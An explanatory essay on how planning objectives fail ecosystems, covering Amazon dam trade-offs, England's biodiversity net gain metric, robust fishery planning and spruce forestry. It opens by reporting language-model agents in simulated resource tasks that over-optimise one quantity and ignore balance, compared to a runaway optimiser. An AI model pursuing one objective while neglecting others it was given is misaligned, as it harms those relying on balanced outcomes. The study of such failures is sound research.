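In one run, GPT-4o mini kept one quantity close to its target but let the other rise about 300 units too high by step 30. The amount it added to the second quantity then grew by 5 units at nearly every step, leaving that quantity 10,984 units above its target by step 99. On the task with diminishing returns, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided its effort sensibly at first, but from step 11 it put everything into one goal and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. A model that simply added the two totals would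 rate that result as highly as 615 and 615. A hint about the need for balance reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare these failures to a runaway optimiser. Some look more like their other explanation, that the model was copying its own recent answers. A program that was maximising its reward would have stopped adding units when the reward it was shown got worse. If a system has stopped responding to its reward, designing a better one won't help.

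The paper gives examples of failures but no overall scores, so it doesn't show how often they happen. Both models date from 2024, and stronger ones may do better. The results are still a good reason to test agents over long runs, because many failures began after a period of good decisions.

### Has an automated planner harmed a real ecosystem?

None of these studies documents an automated planner harming a real ecosystem. This is weak reassurance, because the learned planners and language models in them controlled only simulations, such as GovSim's lake and the walleye simulator.

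The reserve-selection program Marxan informed the 2004 rezoning of Australia's Great Barrier Reef Marine Park. But people choose the targets for such programs and can change the resulting plans before adopting them. Quintero Ossa and colleagues describe tools like CAPTAIN as advice for human decision-makers, and note that legal and political processes determine what an agency protects.

Human involvement also makes harm harder to trace. If an agency protects the wrong valley and a species declines elsewhere, the cause could be the program, the data, the targets or a minister's changes to the plan. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to record what the program recommended, what the agency did, and how wildlife fared in comparable places.

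The closest precedent among the earlier cases is northern cod, where people set quotas based on overestimates of the stock. This wasn't a failure of automated planning, but an automatic rule using the same estimates would also have set the quotas too high. It might have cut them faster once scientists corrected the estimates.

### What software changes

A nineteenth-century forester might wait eighty years to see how a plantation turned out. Training a software agent to manage a walleye fishery took slightly under two hours and covered 6 million simulated years. This speed lets designers discard many bad policies before trying them in a real fishery. But it adds no evidence about processes missing from the simulator, and real outcomes still take as long to appear as they did for the forester.

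A fast search also finds more of the simulator's mistakes. Suppose every available plan is really worth 100, but the simulator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. A person who picks the highest score from ten plans will expect about 108, and a program that picks from a million will predict about 124, but both will get only 100. If the plans differ in value, a large error can also rank a poor plan above a good one.

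Software can also spread one mistake widely. If 100 fisheries each have a 5% chance of adopting a badly flawed harvest rule, and they develop their rules independently, about five will fail and the rest can learn from them. If they all use the same program, there is a 5% chance that they all fail. As in a forest of a single species, the average loss is no higher, but it can come all at once. Quintero Ossa and colleagues present the ability to run the same code on land or sea as an advantage, and it does make good methods easier to share.

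The main argument for software is that it can handle far more objectives than a yield table. CAPTAIN scores plans using 583 species, and Montealegre-Mora and colleagues could switch from total catch to steady catch by changing one line of the reward. Adding an objective can also reduce damage. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (2021) simulates people harvesting a scarce resource. They permanently depleted it in 9.8% of runs at market equilibrium prices, in 4.6% when a learned policymaker set the prices, and in 2.2% when the policymaker's objective also included sustainability. Even then, the stock's lowest point in a run was on average 63% below its equilibrium level.

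## How can objectives protect processes that nobody measures?

Designers can include a process such as soil formation in a planner's objective only if somebody has thought of it and can measure it. They can also restrict the planner so that it does less damage to whatever the objective omits. Each kind of restriction reduces output somewhat, and each can fail.

### Limits that a plan may not cross

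A hard limit is a condition that every plan must meet, however well it scores otherwise. In the earlier example of a 100-hectare district, a law protecting 30 hectares of forest keeps a timber-maximising forester from reducing the true value to zero. The law works even if nobody knows what the protected forest does, because protecting the land also protects its soil, insects and streams.

In the early 1950s the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a *safe minimum standard*, which keeps the stock of a resource above the level at which its loss would become irreversible, unless the cost of doing so is unacceptably high.

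A limit needs a margin for error. Suppose a fish stock collapses below 200 kilotonnes, and survey errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 40 kilotonnes. If managers close the fishery when the *estimate* falls to 200, they have only an even chance of closing it when the true stock reaches 200. To raise that chance to 95%, they have to close it when the estimate falls to 266. Even this margin wouldn't cover the largest errors. Edgar and colleagues found that about one in twelve older stock assessments was more than double the later figure.

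Managers also tend to plan right up to a limit. The forester in the example stops at 70 hectares of timber because that is the legal limit, although 50 would be best. Reserve-selection programs, which treat each habitat target as a minimum, have the same weakness. And officials can change a limit, as Canada did when it redefined how few northern cod counted as a badly depleted stock.

### Showing the trade-offs: dams in the Amazon

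Setting a limit fixes one trade-off in advance. Multi-objective search instead lets people choose a trade-off after seeing the *Pareto frontier*, the set of plans in which no objective can improve without another getting worse.

For example, suppose a government needs two dams and has four sites that would produce equal power. Dam A would trap 30 units of sediment and cut off 10 kilometres of river. The figures are 20 and 20 for B, 5 and 60 for C, and 25 and 50 for D. Assuming the effects simply add up, these are the choices:

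| Dams | Sediment trapped | River cut off (km) | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 50 | 30 | Yes |
| A and C | 35 | 70 | Yes |
| B and C | 25 | 80 | Yes |
| A and D | 55 | 60 | No: A and B do less harm on both counts |
| B and D | 45 | 70 | No: A and C trap less sediment and cut off no more river |
| C and D | 30 | 110 | No: B and C do less harm on both counts |

The table doesn't choose between the top three plans, but it does rule out dam D, which appears in none of them.

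In *Reducing adverse impacts of Amazon hydropower expansion*, Flecker, Shi and colleagues (2022) did this for 158 dams already operating or under construction in the Amazon basin and 351 proposed ones. They scored combinations of these dams on generating capacity and five kinds of environmental damage: altered river flow, broken connections between rivers, trapped sediment, threats to fish diversity and greenhouse gas emissions. The 509 dams can be combined in about 10¹⁵³ ways, so the researchers used an algorithm that solves small parts of the problem and combines the answers, with a guaranteed limit on how far the result can be from the true frontier.

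They then compared the frontier with the dams that countries had built. Between 1914 and 2012, dams reduced the connectivity of the river network by less than 10%. Three very large dams, completed between 2012 and 2016, increased its fragmentation by nearly 40%. With coordinated planning, the countries could have had up to four times as much hydropower for the same loss of connectivity. Connectivity gave the most striking of the five results, and the existing dams were much closer to the frontier on flow regulation and the other measures.

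Optimising a single environmental measure would have caused new problems. Dams high in the Andes break up little of the river network, so they score well on connectivity. But Andean rivers carry most of the sediment that fertilises the floodplains downstream, and dams there trap it. About 60% of the proposed dams are always in the best plans for some measures and never in the best plans for others.

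The area under study also affects which dams are selected. Flecker and colleagues found that 70 of the 144 dams proposed for the Tapajós basin appeared in at least half of the best plans when they considered sediment within that basin alone, but 142 did when they considered the whole Amazon. The Tapajós carries little sediment, so its dams look harmless beside Andean ones.

For a target of 80 gigawatts, the algorithm found about 30 plans on the frontier, with very different effects on fish, sediment and emissions. This range is useful because people can debate which plan to choose. They would not have seen that there was a choice if the program had produced only one best plan.

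The frontier still accounts only for the objectives on its list. If dam D were the only site that spared a fishing village, the table would rule it out before anyone had consulted the villagers. Flecker and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their analysis favours Ecuador's proposed dams but leaves out earthquake risk and the length of the power lines. It also compares ways of building dams without determining whether wind or solar power would make some of them unnecessary. Carla Gomes, one of the researchers, describes the model in Mongabay's *AI model shows how Amazon dams can be made less environmentally damaging* (2022) as an initial filter that can't replace field work with traditional communities.

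### Counting stocks as well as flows

None of the five dam measures tracks the river ecosystem as a stock. Stock accounts can reveal damage before the yearly output changes. The UN's ecosystem accounts include such records, covering an ecosystem's area and condition as well as the services it supplies each year.

Suppose a forest's soil filters water for a town, which saves the town $10 million a year. If the service continued forever, it would be worth $333 million today at a 3% discount rate. Now suppose erosion will end it in 50 years. This year's saving is still $10 million, so an account of flows shows no change. But the value of the asset falls to $257 million, a loss of 23%.

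China's *Gross Ecosystem Product* (GEP) adds up the money value of the services that a region's ecosystems supply in a year, from crops to flood control and tourism. Its designers meant it to be used alongside gross domestic product, which leaves out most of what a forest does for people downstream. Including those services is an improvement, but GEP measures a yearly flow, so it can rise while the soil gets thinner. Because it is a single total, a gain in one service can also hide a loss in another. If tourism in a county grows by 20 million yuan and erosion control loses 10 million, GEP rises by 10 million. GEP can also rise when more people move in downstream, because the same flood protection is then worth more, even if the forest hasn't improved.

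The asset account has a different weakness because it depends on somebody predicting the erosion. Germany kept accounts of the carbon in its forests, but between surveys the experts carried old results forward and missed the dieback.

### Planning for a model that is wrong

If nobody can be sure which model is right, a planner can test each plan against several models and choose the one with the best worst-case outcome. This is one form of *robust planning*.

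The simulated fishery from the previous section gives an example. The simulator assumed a growth rate r of 0.4 and a capacity K of 1,000 kilotonnes. These are the long-run yearly catches, in kilotonnes, if the fleet takes a fixed share of the stock:

| Share taken each year | Simulator correct | Real r is 0.25 | Real K is 600 | Real r is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| 16% | 96 | 58 | 58 | 0 |
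| 5% | 44 | 40 | 26 | 25 |

Across all columns but the last, taking 16% has the best worst case, and it reduces the catch by only 4% if the simulator was right.

As the last column shows, adding a very pessimistic model, in which r is 0.1, lowers the robust choice to 5%. The fleet then gives up more than half its catch to guard against a possibility that may be remote. Whoever decides which models are plausible therefore has great influence over the plan. The method also offers no protection when all the models leave out the same process.

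### Charging for damage that people can't undo

A planner's objective could instead penalise side effects, especially changes that are slow or impossible to reverse. Designers then don't have to list everything of value. They only have to compare the state of the world after the plan with some baseline and penalise the difference.

Suppose a forestry program can earn €1 million by felling a plantation or €1.2 million by felling an old forest. The plantation would take 50 years to regrow and the old forest 300. Without a penalty, the program fells the old forest. With a charge of €2,000 for each year of regrowth, the plantation scores €900,000 and the old forest €600,000, so the program fells the plantation. The program switches to the plantation only when the charge exceeds €800 a year, and the method gives designers no basis for deciding whether to set the charge above or below that threshold.

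The baseline for measuring change is harder to choose than the penalty. If the baseline is the forest as it stands today, the program is penalised for every departure from the present, which favours putting out each fire and holding back each flood. Holling and Meffe warned against this when they advised managers to keep critical natural variation. If the baseline is what would have happened without any action, the penalty depends on a forecast that may be wrong. With either baseline, the program can be penalised only for changes in things that its model includes, so if the model omits soil, there is no penalty for exhausting it.

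### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used *satisficing* to mean accepting the first option that meets a standard, without searching for the best. Like early stopping, it accepts a lower score in return for safety. The loss is often small, because yields change slowly near their maximum.

In the fishery, the largest sustainable catch is 100 kilotonnes a year, from a stock of 500. A manager who accepts 90 can take about 14% of the stock each year and keep 658 kilotonnes of fish in the water, nearly a third more. Forgoing those 10 kilotonnes of catch gives the stock some protection against bad years, poor surveys and other errors in the model.

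But taking about 26% a year also yields 90 kilotonnes, and it leaves only 342 kilotonnes of fish. A rule that accepts any catch of at least 90 kilotonnes doesn't distinguish between the two plans. Satisficing leaves some room to protect the ecosystem, but a manager needs another rule, such as "choose the plan that leaves the most fish", to make use of it.

Choosing among several good plans also lets an agency consider what local people want. When Quintero Ossa and colleagues tested new versions of CAPTAIN on marine species around New Zealand, two of the maps they produced differed by nearly half but left similar numbers of species at risk. An agency that considered only the top-scoring map would have had no reason to look at the other.

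### Revising the objective

Under *adaptive management*, managers treat a policy as an experiment. They write down what they expect, measure what happens and change the policy if the two don't match. In the more ambitious version, they can change the objective as well.

South Australia's foresters changed their policy because second crops of pine grew poorly, and stopped burning the branches left after felling. India's government changed an objective when it began awarding Green Credits for surviving trees instead of saplings planted. There are decades of results from the forestry change, but none yet from the revised credits.

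Monitoring may be too slow to help. Germany surveys its forest soils only about every 15 years (Pfeiffer, Grote and colleagues, 2026, *From simulation to sustainability*). Suppose the soil in a district loses 0.5% of its original nutrients a year and each survey has a typical error of 5%. The difference between two surveys then has a typical error of about 7%, so the loss has to reach roughly 14% before the surveys can clearly detect it. That takes 28 years, so the survey in year 30 would be the first to show it. Satellite images are more frequent, but they don't show what is in the soil.

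Managers may also see the warning and delay acting on it. Canada took three years to go from smaller cod quotas to a moratorium. One defence is to agree in advance on a trigger, such as a stock level below which fishing stops, so that nobody has to win the argument for a closure during a crisis.

Letting people revise an objective is itself risky, because they can weaken a target that has become inconvenient. England has a recent, well-documented case of a detailed measure that had flaws and was revised.

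### England's biodiversity net gain

Since February 2024, England's *biodiversity net gain* policy has required most new developments to increase biodiversity by at least 10%. The National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024) reports that the environment department and its adviser Natural England "use habitat as a proxy for biodiversity", so the government doesn't count species to check the gain.

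The proxy is much richer than a count of hectares. Salamanca Leon, Hallman and colleagues, in *England’s statutory biodiversity metric offers lessons in ensuring metrics for nature markets*, give the formula for a patch of existing habitat:

biodiversity units = area × distinctiveness × condition × strategic significance

Distinctiveness depends on the type of habitat and ranges from 1 to 8. An ecologist judges condition on site and scores it 1 for poor, 2 for moderate or 3 for good. Strategic significance is higher for new habitat that supports a local plan for nature. Further adjustments for new habitat account for how long it takes to mature and how often attempts to create it fail.

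A hectare of grassland with a distinctiveness score of 4, in good condition and with no strategic bonus, is worth 4 × 3 = 12 units. A developer who builds on it must provide 13.2 units, a gain of 10%. If the ecologist wrongly records its condition as moderate, the hectare counts for 8 units and the developer must provide only 8.8. This is recorded as a 10% gain, but it is a 27% loss from the hectare's correct value of 12 units.

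Salamanca Leon and colleagues tested how often ecologists make such mistakes by showing photographs and videos of four habitats to 155 ecologists who do this work or might do it. The ecologists were more likely to recognise poor habitat than good habitat. When the researchers put the error rates into a simulation, some combinations of habitat and condition produced a recorded uplift of 10% even though nothing had improved.

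Even random errors can have this effect. Suppose a hectare is in poor condition at both surveys, and each ecologist has a 30% chance of recording it as moderate. Its units then have a 21% chance of appearing to double and the same chance of appearing to halve. Doubling is a gain of 100% and halving is a loss of only 50%, so the average recorded change is +10.5%. This bias disappears if the units from many sites are added up before the percentage is calculated. An online test is a poor substitute for a site visit, so the true error rates could be higher or lower. The problem also occurs in Australia, where *How variation among field assessments can affect biodiversity offset outcomes* found that differences between assessors added an average of 19% variation to the credits for habitat lost and 34% to the credits for habitat gained, which are harder to assess because the gains have to be predicted.

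Developers can also meet the target honestly in ways its designers may not have wanted. Three hectares of poor grassland with a distinctiveness of 2 are worth 6 units. Leaving aside the adjustments for new habitat, a developer can replace them with 0.55 hectares worth 12 units per hectare and record a 10% gain on less than a fifth of the land. Something like this happened in six council areas that adopted the rule early. A study summarised in CIEEM's *New Study Assesses the Impacts of Biodiversity Net Gain in England* found a 34% reduction in non-urban habitat, which developers generally compensated for by promising smaller, better patches.

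Those promises aren't always easy to enforce. A landowner who sells units from outside a building site has to sign a legal agreement and appear on a public register. But according to the Leverhulme Centre for Nature Recovery's *Building for nature* (2025), gains within the site need neither unless they are "significant". Many developments reach 10% within their own site, and by June 2025 developers had bought less than 2% of the land on the register. New habitats are mostly grassland and other types that are easy to create, while woods and wetlands are rarer.

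According to Salamanca Leon and colleagues, the units rise and fall with most measures of plant diversity but are a poor guide to birds, butterflies and other invertebrates. A developer could therefore complete every assessment correctly and meet every commitment while still reducing the number of bees.

Natural England's *Biodiversity Net Gain (BNG) Evaluation Report* (2026), which consultants wrote using a survey, 14 focus groups and 30 interviews, concluded that the processes were working and that developers were considering ecology earlier. It also found the policy's impact difficult to assess, because few developments under the new rules were complete. These methods can show whether people understand and support a system, but not whether wildlife such as bees has returned.

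*Research shows that BNG is not a block to planning applications* (Tait, Chapman and colleagues, 2026) gives preliminary results for 235 large housing schemes. Approved and rejected applications offered similar percentage gains and would have destroyed similar areas of each habitat. The biodiversity net gain (BNG) rule therefore doesn't seem to stop houses being built, but there is also no sign that it steers permission away from the more damaging schemes.

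The government has since narrowed the policy by exempting sites of up to 0.2 hectares from 6 August 2026, unless the work harms a priority habitat on the site. According to Mondaq's *Government Proposes Targeted Biodiversity Net Gain Reforms*, officials expected this to exempt about half of the residential permissions that would otherwise have had to comply, but to reduce the units that developers compensate for by only about 12%, since small sites hold little habitat. That may well be a sensible trade-off. But Thomson Snell & Passmore's *BNG Update* (2026) reports that the government's own regulatory advisers judged the impact assessment unfit for purpose, partly because it didn't explain why the balance between business and the environment had changed, and partly because its plan for monitoring the effects was weak.

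Large infrastructure projects came under the rule on 2 November 2026. Later that month the Chancellor announced another exemption for housing on previously developed sites of up to 1.5 hectares. Legal 500's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) notes that the timetable is still to come.

### Who chooses the objective?

Ministers, builders, ecologists and residents were able to argue about what net gain should measure because the formula is public. A program's objective can be much harder to contest. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, who trained software to set fishing quotas, warn that algorithms in conservation raise questions of ethics and power, particularly when they are opaque or owned by a company.

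The choice of weights can change which plan a program picks for the four dam sites. If the program simply adds the units of sediment to the kilometres of river, dams A and B have the lowest total harm, at 80, compared with 105 for each of the other two plans on the frontier. If somebody gives sediment three times the weight, the totals become 180 for A and B, 175 for A and C, and 155 for B and C, so B and C becomes the least harmful plan. Farmers on the floodplain would prefer the second weighting, while people who travel by boat or catch migratory fish would prefer the first. Both calculations are correct, so an engineer who sets the weight is settling a political dispute.

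To challenge such a decision, people need to know the objectives, the weights and the limits, and which plans the program rejected. They also need someone who is obliged to answer them, and the right to have the program run again with a different weight. A right to comment on the finished map helps much less, because most of the alternatives have been ruled out by then.

Openness doesn't guarantee that everyone counts equally. Flecker and colleagues estimate that about 30 million people in the Amazon depend on its rivers, and most of them will never use an online map of Pareto-optimal dams. The Leverhulme Centre notes that residents in England care about public access and the number of species in a new habitat, neither of which the net gain formula rewards directly. Giving people a say can also lead to a worse result for wildlife if they vote for tidy lawns. That risk is an argument for hard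 limits on what a vote can decide, although someone would still have to choose those limits.

### Rewriting the plan for a spruce district

A forest office whose only goal was to produce as much timber as possible from a 1,000-hectare district could plant spruce everywhere. At the average growth rates in Germany's latest inventory, this would yield 13,000 cubic metres a year.

Any new objective depends on what the office's software can represent. Pfeiffer and colleagues reviewed 11 models that could project the future of Germany's forests:

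| Quantity | Models that report it, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Carbon in trees and dead wood | 11 |
| Timber harvest | 10 |
| Carbon in the soil | 8 |
| Volume of dead wood | 7 |
| Nitrogen in the soil | 4 |
| Yearly water shortage | 3 |

The models are strongest on wood and weakest on the soil and water that the wood depends on. Most of them omit phosphorus and soil organisms. An office that chose its software for the quality of its timber forecasts could easily end up with a program that can't represent drought.

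With one of the better models, the office could keep timber as its goal and add the following:

| Addition | What it would have caught | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit:** no spruce on sites that the model rates as too dry | Much of the lowland spruce that died after 2018 | Upland sites that were wet enough until the climate warmed |
| **Limit:** no large block of a single species and age | Slow regrowth after the dieback, and some of the beetles' spread | A drought that harms every species |
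| **Limit:** leave branches, needles and old dead wood on the ground | Nutrient losses from clearing the forest floor | Nutrients that leave in the trunks |
| **Stock:** standing wood by species and age, measured and not carried forward | The 16% fall in standing spruce that steady harvests concealed | Anything that happens between surveys |
| **Stock:** soil nutrients on fixed plots | A slow decline from one crop to the next | Harmful microbes around the roots |
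| **Trigger:** a new survey and a new plan if damaged trees exceed a fifth of the harvest | The dieback, well before damaged trees reached three quarters of the harvest in 2020 | The first wave of deaths |
| **Trigger:** soil tests and trial plots if a new crop grows 10% less than the last one did at the same age | The kind of decline that Plochmann described | Losses that better seedlings or nitrogen from the air make up for |

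Some of these additions conflict. Old dead wood shelters insects and feeds the soil, but bark beetles breed in freshly fallen spruce, so crews would have to remove the fresh spruce and leave the old wood. The figures of a fifth and 10% are also judgements. Lower figures would give earlier warnings but more false alarms.

The lost yield is easy to estimate. If the office plants beech on 200 hectares that are too dry for spruce and leaves another 50 hectares of steep slope unfelled to protect the streams, the yield falls by 12%, to 11,490 cubic metres a year. Beech accounts for 860 cubic metres of the loss and the slopes for 650. The true loss is probably smaller, because spruce would have grown worse than average on the dry ground. Smaller blocks would add to the cost of felling.

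A forester in 1850 could not have applied the limit on dry sites, because it requires a model of soil water and some knowledge of the coming climate. But he or she could have kept the blocks small, left the branches on the ground and spared the steep slopes without knowing anything about beetles, phosphorus or carbon. These blunt rules are the plan's best protection for processes that nobody has identified yet. They are also the hardest to defend when timber prices are high, because the office can't say exactly what they are for.

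The plan still leaves out the villagers' grazing, firewood and medicinal bark. The office would learn of that loss only by asking the villagers, because no survey of trees or soil would reveal it.
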